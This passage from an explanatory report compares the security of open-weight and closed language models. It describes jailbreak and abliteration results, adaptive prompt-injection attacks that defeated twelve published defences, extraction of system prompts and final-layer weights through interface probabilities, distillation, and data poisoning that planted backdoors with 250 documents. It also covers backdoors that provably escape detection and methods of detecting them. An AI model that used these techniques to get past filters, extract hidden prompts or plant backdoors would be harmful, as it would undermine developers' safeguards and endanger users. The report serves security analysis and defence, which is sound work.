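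Researchers with access to a model's internals can also learn why an attack works. Models comply more often with harmful requests written in languages that are rare in their training data. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that models use largely the same internal mechanism to refuse in every language, but are worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in languages other than English. Safety training in more languages reduces the problem, and developers of closed models can do this too.

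Understanding how abliteration works has likewise helped defenders as well as attackers. ReFAT imitates abliteration during training, so that the model learns to refuse without depending on the pattern an attacker would remove. It failed the tests by Hossain and colleagues. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* proposes a newer version of the idea and reports that this version makes both abliteration and fine-tuning less successful.

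Open weights let outsiders test a model without asking its developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. In its capability tests, CAISI also used versions of three closed US models that the public cannot get, with their system-level safeguards switched off.

The next model in the series, GLM-5.3, was independently assessed several times within about two months. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security company Irregular had the model attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. Anthropic, a competitor, found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, and that fairly simple techniques bypassed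 its safeguards. A company choosing a model for its email assistant can read such findings before deciding.

Open research can also measure the effects of defences that developers use but do not describe. EleutherAI notes that some developers say they filter training data for safety, but that none has published its method, the amount of data removed or the exact effect on the model. *Deep Ignorance* measured the effect of such filtering, and any developer can use the result, including one that publishes nothing. It is hard to establish how often closed developers adopt such work, because they do not publish their methods.

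Zingg and colleagues still conclude that attackers currently gain more than defenders, because repairing a model is expensive and an attacker can keep using the old version. That argument is strongest for misuse, where the attacker chooses which copy to run. In a prompt injection, the victim chooses the model, so if researchers find that an open-weight model follows injected instructions too readily, a company that uses it in an email assistant can switch to a better one. The attacker's old copy is then useful only to the extent that attacks developed on it also work on the new model.

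### Why attack-rate comparisons do not isolate openness

The network-equipment company Cisco tested eight open-weight models with jailbreaks spread over several messages. Success rates ranged from 25.86% for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 92.78% for Mistral Large 2. These results are not evidence that open weights made the models easier to break, because Cisco's testers attacked all eight as black boxes and included no closed model. Openness also cannot explain the differences among the eight, since all of them are open. Cisco suggests that the differences reflect the developers' priorities, since Google put more effort into safety training, while Meta and Mistral tend to leave protection to whoever deploys the model.

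Comparisons between Chinese and US models have a similar problem. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* describes a CAISI evaluation in which DeepSeek's models complied with jailbroken requests in 95% to 100% of tests, and US models in 5% to 12%. The US group included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight, so the test did not separate open models from closed ones.

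When CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, it left the developers' filters on for the closed US models and added none to the Chinese ones. This setup matches what most users of each would encounter, but the results for the US models reflect the filters as well as the models themselves. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded less often on closed models than on open ones, partly because the closed models' moderation systems caught some of the attacks.

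Developers also make very different decisions about what a model should refuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI, in which Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more of these tasks, though an attacker could later have undone that training.

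*SoK* (2025) shows how misleading a single attack rate can be. It reports the results of the same 16 black-box attacks on open and closed models:

| Share of cases | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer after the attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |
| Harmful answer only because of the attack | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Harmful answer to the plain request, but not after the attack | 4.2% | 20.3% |

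The attacks themselves caused almost the same share of harmful answers in the open and closed models, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the open models' worse result in the first row seems to come from requests they would have answered without any attack. In many other cases, the attack garbled a request that an open model would otherwise have answered. The attack rate therefore mostly reflects how readily the models answered plain requests, which depends on their safety training.

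### A comparison that would isolate access

To measure how much access helps attackers, testers would have to attack the same model with different levels of access while keeping the requests, the definition of success, and the attackers' time and computing power the same.

| Condition | What attackers can do | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with protections | Send prompts through filters and usage limits | |
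| Hosted, without protections | Send prompts freely | The effect of filters and limits |
| Weights readable | Use gradients and activations to find prompts for an unaltered model | The value of seeing inside |
| Weights alterable | Fine-tune or abliterate the model | The value of changing it |

Testers could do this with any open-weight model, or with a closed model if its developer gave them private access to the weights. They should also record how capable the model remains, as Hossain and colleagues did, because the last condition can produce a model that complies but is useless.

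Parts of this design already exist. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the joint UK and US test of Kimi K3, in which the closed US models ran with their system-level safeguards off. This makes a comparison of ability fairer. Tests of refusals could also turn these safeguards off. Anzen Research ran Kimi K3 with and without the provider's filter, and some results changed several-fold. It warns that some of its figures for refusals and knowledge partly measure the provider's behaviour. But the reasoning mode also differed between the two configurations, so the filter may not account for the whole change.

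Even a perfect version of this test would hold the attackers' effort fixed, so it could not measure how publication changes that effort. Researchers could study this by comparing the jailbreaks reported before and after a developer publishes a model it had previously only hosted. They would have to allow for a surge of attention like the one after the Claude Code leak.

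## What withheld weights and hidden defences protect

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system's security may depend on a secret key but not on a secret design. A model's weights don't clearly belong to either category. If they are part of the design, developers should assume that attackers will eventually get them, but if they are more like a key, withholding them is ordinary good practice.

### Weights as design or key

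A model's weights resemble an encryption key in some ways. A developer can publish the model's architecture and training method and withhold only the weights, much as a bank can use a public encryption method with a private key. Nobody could guess the billions of numbers that make up the weights, but anyone who obtains them can run the model and change how it behaves.

Weights do the job of a program's code, since they determine how the model responds to every input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, gives two conditions that a legitimate secret generally meets. Its owner must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and people who query the system must not be able to extract any information about it. A system that hides a number by adding it to every output fails the second condition, because anyone who knows the correct output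 can subtract it from the actual output to recover the number.

Weights do not meet the condition of being easy to replace. A company that leaks its email assistant's password can change it within minutes, but a developer that leaks weights would have to train a new model. Even then, the new model might share many of the old one's weaknesses, because attacks often transfer between similar models. An attacker can therefore practise on a similar model, whereas an almost correct cipher key would not let them read anything.

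*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives two further reasons to prefer keys over other secrets. People can use different keys in different places, so losing one does limited damage. If a key is random, they can also calculate how much work it would take to guess. But developers often serve the same weights to all their customers, and nobody can calculate how close an attacker could get by training a similar model.

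*Sitatapatra* (2019) describes an attempt to put a real key inside a neural network by building a different secret function into each copy of an image-recognition network. An attacker with access to one copy could still find images that fooled it, but those images did not fool a copy with a different key. Giving every cheap mass-market device its own key would be impractical, according to the paper.

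Weights are therefore closer to a design, but a developer can still have good reason to withhold them. CITP compares cryptographers with a navy that has to get a troopship across an ocean. The navy can't encrypt the ship, so it has to keep the route secret. Developers are in a position like the navy's, because no replaceable key can stop people from removing a downloaded model's refusals.

### Control over a hosted model

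Withholding the weights forces everyone to use the model through the developer's servers. The developer can then limit queries, watch for misuse, ban accounts and change filters, none of which it can do with a downloaded copy.

Limits on repeated attempts can work even when attackers know about them. A cash machine that keeps a card after three wrong PINs still stops a thief who knows the rule. Likewise, a ban after 20 jailbreak attempts restricts attackers equally whether or not they know the limit.

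But attackers can get around a limit on queries per account by opening more accounts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and each account allows 20 attempts, using ten accounts instead of one raises an attacker's overall chance from 18% to 87%. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem for one kind of query limit. To stop people from spreading queries over many accounts, a provider has to pool its records of what all its users ask, which threatens their privacy. A provider can instead use tools that look for suspicious patterns of queries, but attackers can often evade them.

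Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that today's mass attacks, such as worms, usually all fail or all succeed against a given target. AI agents could instead vary each attempt and learn from the results. Lohn finds that small increases in the number or quality of layered defences can compensate for exponential growth in attacks.

If a filter misses one attack in 100, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average to get past it. Two such filters raise this to 10,000 attempts and three to a million, but only if the filters fail independently.

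Hosting a model does not help if developers make little use of the control this gives them. When Struppek and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its developer's own interface, simple jailbreaks worked almost every time.

### When hiding a defence helps

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain why soldiers value secrecy while many computer-security experts distrust it. He published a fuller model in 2004. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, whether disclosure improves security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

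| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Swire uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain when disclosure helps attackers. A trespasser may fall into it the first time, but anyone who sees this happen will walk around it. Hiding a defence therefore helps most against a first attack, and less if attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn.

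A public model interface is close to the worst case for hidden defences, because attempts take little effort, the reply usually shows whether an attempt worked, and people post successful jailbreaks online. A developer that keeps its filter's rules secret should expect attackers to work out many of them.

Prompt injection can be different, because an attacker who emails instructions to a company's assistant may see no reply, and so may not know whether a filter caught the message or the model ignored it. Secrecy helps protect an assistant that the company built for its own staff, since the attacker learns little from each failure. If the company bought a mass-market product instead, the attacker can buy the same product and practise on it.

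*Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) quotes a mailing-list exchange between Swire and the security specialist Dave Aitel about repeated attack attempts. Aitel argued that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this may not be possible if the program runs on somebody else's system. Aitel's objection applies fully to a downloaded model, but Swire's exception covers a hosted model only if the developer cuts attackers off.

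Swire also distinguishes the pit from a hidden camera. Attackers learn where the pit is when somebody falls in, but they can walk past a camera many times without noticing it. A filter that refuses a request is like the pit, while a monitoring system that records the request without changing the reply is like the camera. Details of the monitoring can therefore stay secret for longer. An immediate ban would reveal some of them, because the attacker could guess which request caused it.

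Defenders can also change their hidden defences so that attackers can't rely on what they learned from earlier attacks. The developer of a hosted model can do this by changing its filters unpredictably. This protects only against attacks that depended on the old filters. If the model itself has a weakness, attackers can look for another way to reach it.

It is hard to measure how quickly secrecy loses its value. In a comment on Adam Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. He also expected companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society, so a developer's decision to keep something secret is weak evidence that secrecy makes it safer.

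### What outsiders can learn through the interface

A system prompt is easy to replace, but outsiders can often extract it, sometimes just by getting the model to repeat it. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a less direct attack, which infers a hidden prompt from the probabilities of the tokens that could come next. This works because the prompt influences all of these probabilities.

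The attack needs the probabilities of a fixed set of tokens. Some interfaces reveal these indirectly by letting users add a bias, which makes a chosen token more or less likely. An attacker can raise the bias until the model picks that token, then calculate its original probability from the bias needed. Each further query halves the uncertainty, so ten more make the estimate about 1,000 times as precise.

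Designers should therefore write system prompts on the assumption that attackers will read them. An instruction never to send attachments outside the company can still work after the prompt is published, especially if ordinary code also enforces it, but a password in the prompt is no longer secret.

#### Extracting part of the weights

Outsiders can also extract a small part of the weights. Carlini and colleagues attacked a model's final layer, which turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If **g** is the list of internal numbers and **W** is the matrix of weights in this layer, the scores are

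**z** = **W** × **g**.

The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. Some LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and an *h* of 4,096.

Suppose a tiny model has three tokens and a width, *h*, of 2. Each answer gives three scores, which define a point in three-dimensional space. Because **W** has only two columns, all these points lie on a plane. Once an attacker has two answers that point in different directions, every later answer is a combination of them. With a real model, the attacker collects answers until new ones stop adding directions. The number of directions found is *h*.

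The same data reveal **W** itself, but only multiplied by an unknown matrix. The researchers recovered this layer for OpenAI's small models ada and babbage for about $4 and $12. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish them.

The researchers knew of no production interface that showed every token's score, but some showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let users add a bias to a token's score. Making one token less likely slightly raises the probability of the others, and the size of the increase reveals how likely that token was before. If a bias of −1 on one token raises the top token's probability from 60% to 64%, the biased token originally had a probability of about 10%.

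OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the attack. Another team found the same weakness at about the same time, so keeping quiet would probably not have protected the providers for long. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model.

They had suggested that a provider could remove the bias setting, or make the attack about ten times as expensive by stopping users from combining the setting with probabilities. The provider could also deceive attackers by adding false dimensions to the final layer, which in one example made a version of GPT-2 with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024.

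*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now show only the probability of the token the model chose, and no longer let users bias that choice. Ellis and colleagues still estimated model widths from these probabilities. They sent strange strings of characters that made the next token hard to predict, and sampled until the same set of tokens had appeared for many prompts. They also measured how long the model took to begin its answer, to estimate its number of layers and total parameters.

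The attack's estimates of width for 32 open models of known size were wrong by 23% on average and exactly right in four cases. Its estimates of depth and total size were wrong by about 53% for models with at least three billion parameters. The attack needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million tokens. The restrictions did not stop the leak, but they made it much more expensive and less precise, even though attackers knew about them.

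Small details of an interface can undo such restrictions. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, studied interfaces that hide all probabilities but still accept biases. Adding a bias to a token's score causes a slight rounding error, which can change which token the model chooses. Chen and Gong recovered a small model's entire final layer, in scrambled form, by observing only the chosen tokens. They also found that a simple change to the order of the calculation suppresses the leak caused by rounding. Providers that no longer accept biases are not exposed to this attack.

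#### Imitating a model

Distillation copies a model's behaviour instead of its weights. The attacker collects outputs from a hosted model and trains another model to imitate them. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) applied this to embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a search program can find passages with similar meanings. The copies imitated paid models from OpenAI and Cohere accurately and cheaply.

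An attacker could use such a copy to write a passage that ranks highly in searches that use the original model. An email assistant that searches a user's mailbox with that model might then retrieve the attacker's message. Changing the interface is a limited defence against distillation, because the attacker learns from the same answers that customers pay for. Query limits can make copying slower and more expensive.

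### Defences that only hid the attacker's signals

Some defences leave a weakness in place and make it harder to find. Researchers learned this from image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after an attacker changes its pixels slightly. Attackers use gradients to choose the changes, so several defences made the gradients useless. In *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that attackers could get around such defences.

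Suppose a defence rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of ten before classifying the picture. Changing a pixel from 52 to 53 has no effect, because both become 50. The gradient is therefore zero, which gives a standard attack no direction to search. But changing the pixel from 54 to 55 can still affect the answer, because 55 rounds to 60. An attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding were absent, follow it, and test the result on the defended classifier.

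A failed attack may mean only that the attack was unsuitable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* applies Kerckhoffs's principle to tests of defences. A defence that withstands attackers with full knowledge will also withstand those with less, but the reverse is not true.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve published defences

Developers often test defences for language models against a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences. They proposed prompts, scored the results and revised the best prompts, either automatically or with human testers. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

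| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden tests | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% or 95% for MELON |

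The researchers warn against ranking the defences by these rates, because they used different tests for different defences. But comparing fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defence is still useful. A standard set of prompt injections had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, while adaptive attacks in the same setting succeeded 96% of the time.

The two results for MELON come closest to measuring what a hidden defence adds. MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a secret instruction to summarise the material. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, the material probably contains an injected command, because the user's request was present only in the first run.

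Attackers who knew nothing about the MELON defence succeeded 76% of the time, because their search happened to find injections that worked only in the real run. Attackers who knew how MELON worked could look for such injections deliberately, and succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore raised the share of attacks that failed from 5% to 24%. That is a real benefit, but most attacks would still succeed against a company that relied on it. These figures come from one defence on one model.

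Data Sentinel relies on a secret phrase, which is more like a proper key and is easy to replace. It instructs a model to repeat the phrase while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails, Data Sentinel flags the text as having hijacked the model. Attackers got past this check without learning the phrase. They wrote text that subtly redefined the user's task but left the model able to repeat the phrase, so replacing the phrase does not help.

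The filters also did badly. Google's proprietary Model Armor did no better than PIGuard, whose design is public. Combining several filters did not solve the problem, because one input could get past all of them. Lohn's argument for layers therefore applies only weakly to filters that miss the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Their results do not show how well the same defences would work on a well-controlled server. The automated attack on the filters received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, and a provider can withhold those scores. The researchers also placed no tight limit on computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. One well-known automated attack needs about 256,000 queries to improve a string of 20 tokens. A provider could detect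 and block so many queries from one account.

Human attackers needed less feedback than the automated search. In an online contest with more than 500 participants, they succeeded in every scenario, even with limited information about the system. The automated search succeeded only 69% of the time on a selected set of these scenarios. The human result counts the contestants as a group, so a single attacker might well have failed in some scenarios. However, an attacker who fails can use a method that someone else has published.

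Filters on hosted models stop many known attacks. The filters on Claude models, for example, block most of the jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. But those jailbreaks are a fixed set, and results from the 12 published defences suggest that attackers who adapt to the filters would do better.

Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers the details of every defence in a system. A developer can share these details under a confidentiality agreement without making them public. The test then measures how well the defences work against attackers who know the details, and any remaining secrecy is an extra obstacle for real attackers.

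## Why flaws in a trained model are hard to repair and verify

Filters and bans can stop some attackers from exploiting a model's weaknesses, but the weaknesses remain in its weights. Removing them is much harder than fixing a coding error, and verifying that they are gone is even harder.

### A coding error and a jailbreak

Two flaws in the email assistant illustrate the difference. Its agent code never checks who owns a mailbox, and its model writes a fraudulent message if an employee asks for it as a scene in a novel. The company can deal with the missing check in five steps:

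1. Find: an employee notices that she can open the director's mail and reports it.
2. Locate: an engineer traces her request to the function that fetches mailboxes.
3. Patch: the engineer adds a few lines that compare the mailbox's owner with the person asking.
4. Distribute: the company updates its server, or sends customers the new version through an automatic updater.
5. Confirm: a tester asks for somebody else's mailbox, gets an error, and reads the new lines to see that they cover every route to the function.

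Any of these steps can fail or take a long time, but the engineer knows which lines caused the problem and can see that the new ones correct it.

The jailbreak is easy to find, since anyone can type the request and read the answer, but its cause is hard to locate. No line of code makes an exception for novels, and the weights that produce the fraudulent message also produce the assistant's useful answers.

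If a model writes a harmful message when asked for it as a scene in a story, its developer can train it further on examples of refusing such requests. The new version may still write the message as part of a film script, or it may start refusing harmless fiction. Every customer gets the new version at once if the developer hosts the model, but if the weights are public, each user has to decide to download it.

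Testing can only estimate how often a repair fails. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 random rewordings of the request that exposed the flaw, and none works. The tester can then be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of such rewordings succeed. If the true rate is 0.3%, an attacker who makes another 1,000 random attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also choose their wordings deliberately, which is why adaptive attacks succeed much more often than fixed ones.

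### Four differences between models and software

Zingg and colleagues give four reasons why the security arguments for open-source software do not apply to a language model as a whole: outsiders cannot reproduce the model, people cannot interpret it, developers cannot easily patch it, and its flaws can harm people who do not run it.

A reproducible build lets anyone compile a program's published source code in a controlled way and compare the result, bit by bit, with the version the developer distributes. Not all software can be checked this way, but Andres Freund could still compare files to confirm that the XZ Utils release did not match its public source code. Outsiders cannot make such a comparison for most models. Few organisations could afford to retrain a large model, and even those that could would get different weights from the same data and code, because training is not deterministic.

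Low interpretability is also a matter of degree, since experts missed Heartbleed in code they could read. But with a model, even an expert who examines the right weights may not recognise the flaw. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes an experiment on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, in which a fixed trigger made the models continue English text in French or German. The researchers found internal features that distinguished prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly. These features did not necessarily control the switch of language, but removing certain other features suppressed it. This is progress towards locating a flaw, although the researchers knew the trigger from the start. Zingg and colleagues add that low interpretability also hinders attackers, who cannot be sure what a poisoned document will do to a model.

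Developers can patch a model with less computation than retraining takes, either by fine-tuning it on safe answers or by unlearning, which trains it to lose a particular piece of knowledge or ability. Zingg and colleagues cite studies in which such methods failed to remove the problem and sometimes only made it harder to notice. They conclude that a developer can be certain of removing a vulnerability only by retraining the model from scratch.

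Retraining probably offers less certainty than that. A developer who knows which documents created a backdoor can leave them out of the next training run. But no particular document causes the novel-writing jailbreak, so a new model trained the same way would probably have the same weakness. Zingg and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to patch a model so that it produces only safe outputs.

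Partial repairs can weaken some backdoors and strengthen others. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested pruning, which deletes parts of a network, on models with backdoors. Deleting half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the success rate of backdoors that switched off refusals from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three-quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge. For backdoors that made answers hostile, deleting 90% of the components raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while general knowledge fell to the level of guessing.

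### Why nobody can recall published weights

The fourth difference is that a flaw in a model can harm people who have never used the model. Suppose 1,000 companies run a mail server with a security hole. Each has its own reasons to install the fix, and if 990 do, attackers have only ten targets left. Now suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model that will explain how to make a weapon if they phrase the request cleverly. If 990 of them switch to a safer version, the danger may not fall at all, because the ten who keep the old one may be those who want the explanation.

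A software company can press users to update by showing warnings or disabling old versions. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because people run the model offline with serving software of their own choice. An attacker might still switch to a newer model because it is more capable, but could then remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Zingg and colleagues therefore argue that developers must test a model before release on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it.

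This argument is about misuse. Users do want repairs for backdoors and vulnerabilities to prompt injection, but may not get them. No established channel delivers updates to downloaded models, and users who work offline may never learn that an update exists. If a company has fine-tuned its copy, the developer's changes may not fit the altered weights or may break what the company has built.

Permanence also has a benefit, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded model from the people who depend on it. By contrast, US export controls temporarily cut off access to Anthropic's closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in 2026.

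Closed models share all four problems, but hosting helps with two of them.

| Problem | In a closed model | What hosting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Limited reproducibility | Outsiders cannot check how the developer trained the model, or be sure that the interface runs the advertised one | Nothing |
| Low interpretability | The developer's own staff cannot reliably predict behaviour from the weights | Nothing |
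| Difficult patching | Fine-tuning and unlearning are just as unreliable | The developer can add a filter or replace the model for everyone |
| Harm to other people | A jailbreak can harm people who never use the model | The developer can withdraw the vulnerable version |

The advantage is greatest when a developer can block an attack quickly without understanding its cause, which a filter sometimes makes possible. It disappears if the weights leak, and shrinks if the developer keeps old versions available for customers who rely on them.

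### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Backdoors are the hardest flaws to address through open scrutiny, because someone designs them to stay hidden in ordinary use. A tester can find a jailbreak by trying many requests, but will see a backdoor's effect only by happening to use its trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much training data an attacker has to control to plant a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, and then produces gibberish.

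A poisoning attack that failed with 100 documents worked with 250 on every size of model tested, even though the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

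Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and again success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect, so a backdoor planted early may fade before release. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and an attacker might need more poisoned documents to make an assistant do something more complex, such as forwarding invoices.

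Publishing the training data does little to expose so few poisoned documents. If every document in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 would be poisoned. A volunteer who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Automatic filters can scan an entire dataset, but they catch only the kinds of text they are designed to flag. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests a common kind of filter, which flags text that another language model predicts poorly. When set to flag no more than 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. A filter for unusually predictable text would have done far better on those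 two datasets. But attackers who know how a filter works can write documents that pass it, so a developer who publishes the filter along with the data also helps attackers.

Attackers can make inspection harder still. Zingg and colleagues cite work in which the poisoned documents never contained the planted behaviour word for word, and other work in which a hidden ability stayed encrypted until the trigger appeared. If a developer publishes the web addresses of its training documents instead of their text, the poisoned text may be gone by the time anyone looks. A reviewer who finds poisoned documents cannot easily prove that the developer planted them, because somebody else may have put them on the web.

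An open pipeline does help against one form of poisoning, in which a dishonest developer can influence a model by choosing its training data and the order in which it is used, without adding anything false. Reviewers can look for this in the code that loads the data.

### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Better detectors might not solve the problem, because there are theoretical limits to what they can do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few digits of any application so that the model approves it. The paper proves two results about whether the bank could detect this backdoor.

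The simpler one works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. To change the model's answer on an application, the company hides a valid signature in small details, such as the last digits of the amount. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find any input on which its answer differs from that of a version without the check. The proof does not cover an inspector who can read the weights and might notice the added check.

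The stronger result does cover such an inspector, but only for particular training methods. These methods first draw random numbers to set part of the network, then fit the rest to the data. The company follows the agreed method on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with ones constructed to contain the backdoor. Even if the bank sees the finished model, the training data and the constructed numbers, it cannot tell those numbers from ordinary random ones in any reasonable time, unless it can solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

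The proof for one method, random Fourier features, assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for simple networks with one hidden layer assumes that it is hard to find a planted pattern in random data. Neither proof covers large language models. Both also assume a dishonest trainer who controls the randomness used in training, and someone who only posts poisoned web pages lacks that control.

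Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this last assumption matters. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The attacker uses a secret rule to decide which inputs are triggers, and supplies 1,000 examples labelled by that rule. If the model learns the rule from them, a defender with 1,000 similar labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises triggers. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training also fails.

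Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The argument assumes that the defender has a representative set of inputs that set off the backdoor, but the first sign of a well-hidden backdoor may be the attack itself. It also assumes that the defender knows how the developer trained the model, which is easier to find out if the training pipeline is public. The argument therefore shows how defenders can reconstruct a trigger rule after an incident, but not how to discover beforehand that a model has one.

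### How well detectors work

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research on finding backdoors in open-weight models. According to The Hacker News (2026), the resulting scanner looks for three signals, and Microsoft says it raises few false alarms. The scanner depends partly on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, because some of them should then appear when the model generates text without a prompt.

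*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests that premise on a different kind of backdoor, triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger, and even that text would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only this premise, not the whole scanner, but Hughes and colleagues also note that the scanner's design assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of each prompt.

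Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters to test whether a defender could recover the trigger. The defender has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. A company that downloads an open-weight model for its email assistant is in roughly the same position.

The simplest method worked best. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and counted how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. Ranked by this count, the real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never recovered it, and instead produced strings that worked as ordinary jailbreaks.

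The researchers had put the trigger on the list, so this test shows whether a defender would recognise the trigger, not whether the defender would think of trying it. A defender can try each token in a vocabulary of 100,000, but that vocabulary allows ten billion two-token phrases and a million billion three-token phrases.

Jailbreaks also obscured the results. One model was supposed to label requests as safe or unsafe, but 97% of the random tokens made it label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's high rank was uninformative. A second measurement, based on how strongly the unwanted behaviour depends on the model's weights, removed most of these false positives. Hughes and colleagues add that a model with so many jailbreaks is suspicious in itself, and a company could reject it without finding the trigger.

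Some triggers were broader than the attacker intended. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model to react to various names for Joe Biden, it also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which gives a defender more chances to notice. But they also built models that wrote negatively about one public figure whenever that person came up. No special phrase sets this off, so a defender who doesn't already suspect that this person is the target has little to search for.

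Defenders can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method, which adds random noise to each input to destroy the small changes that carry the attacker's signal. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it. Zingg and colleagues cite later theoretical work on a wrapper that removes some backdoors from both open and closed models.

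### Checking how a developer made the weights

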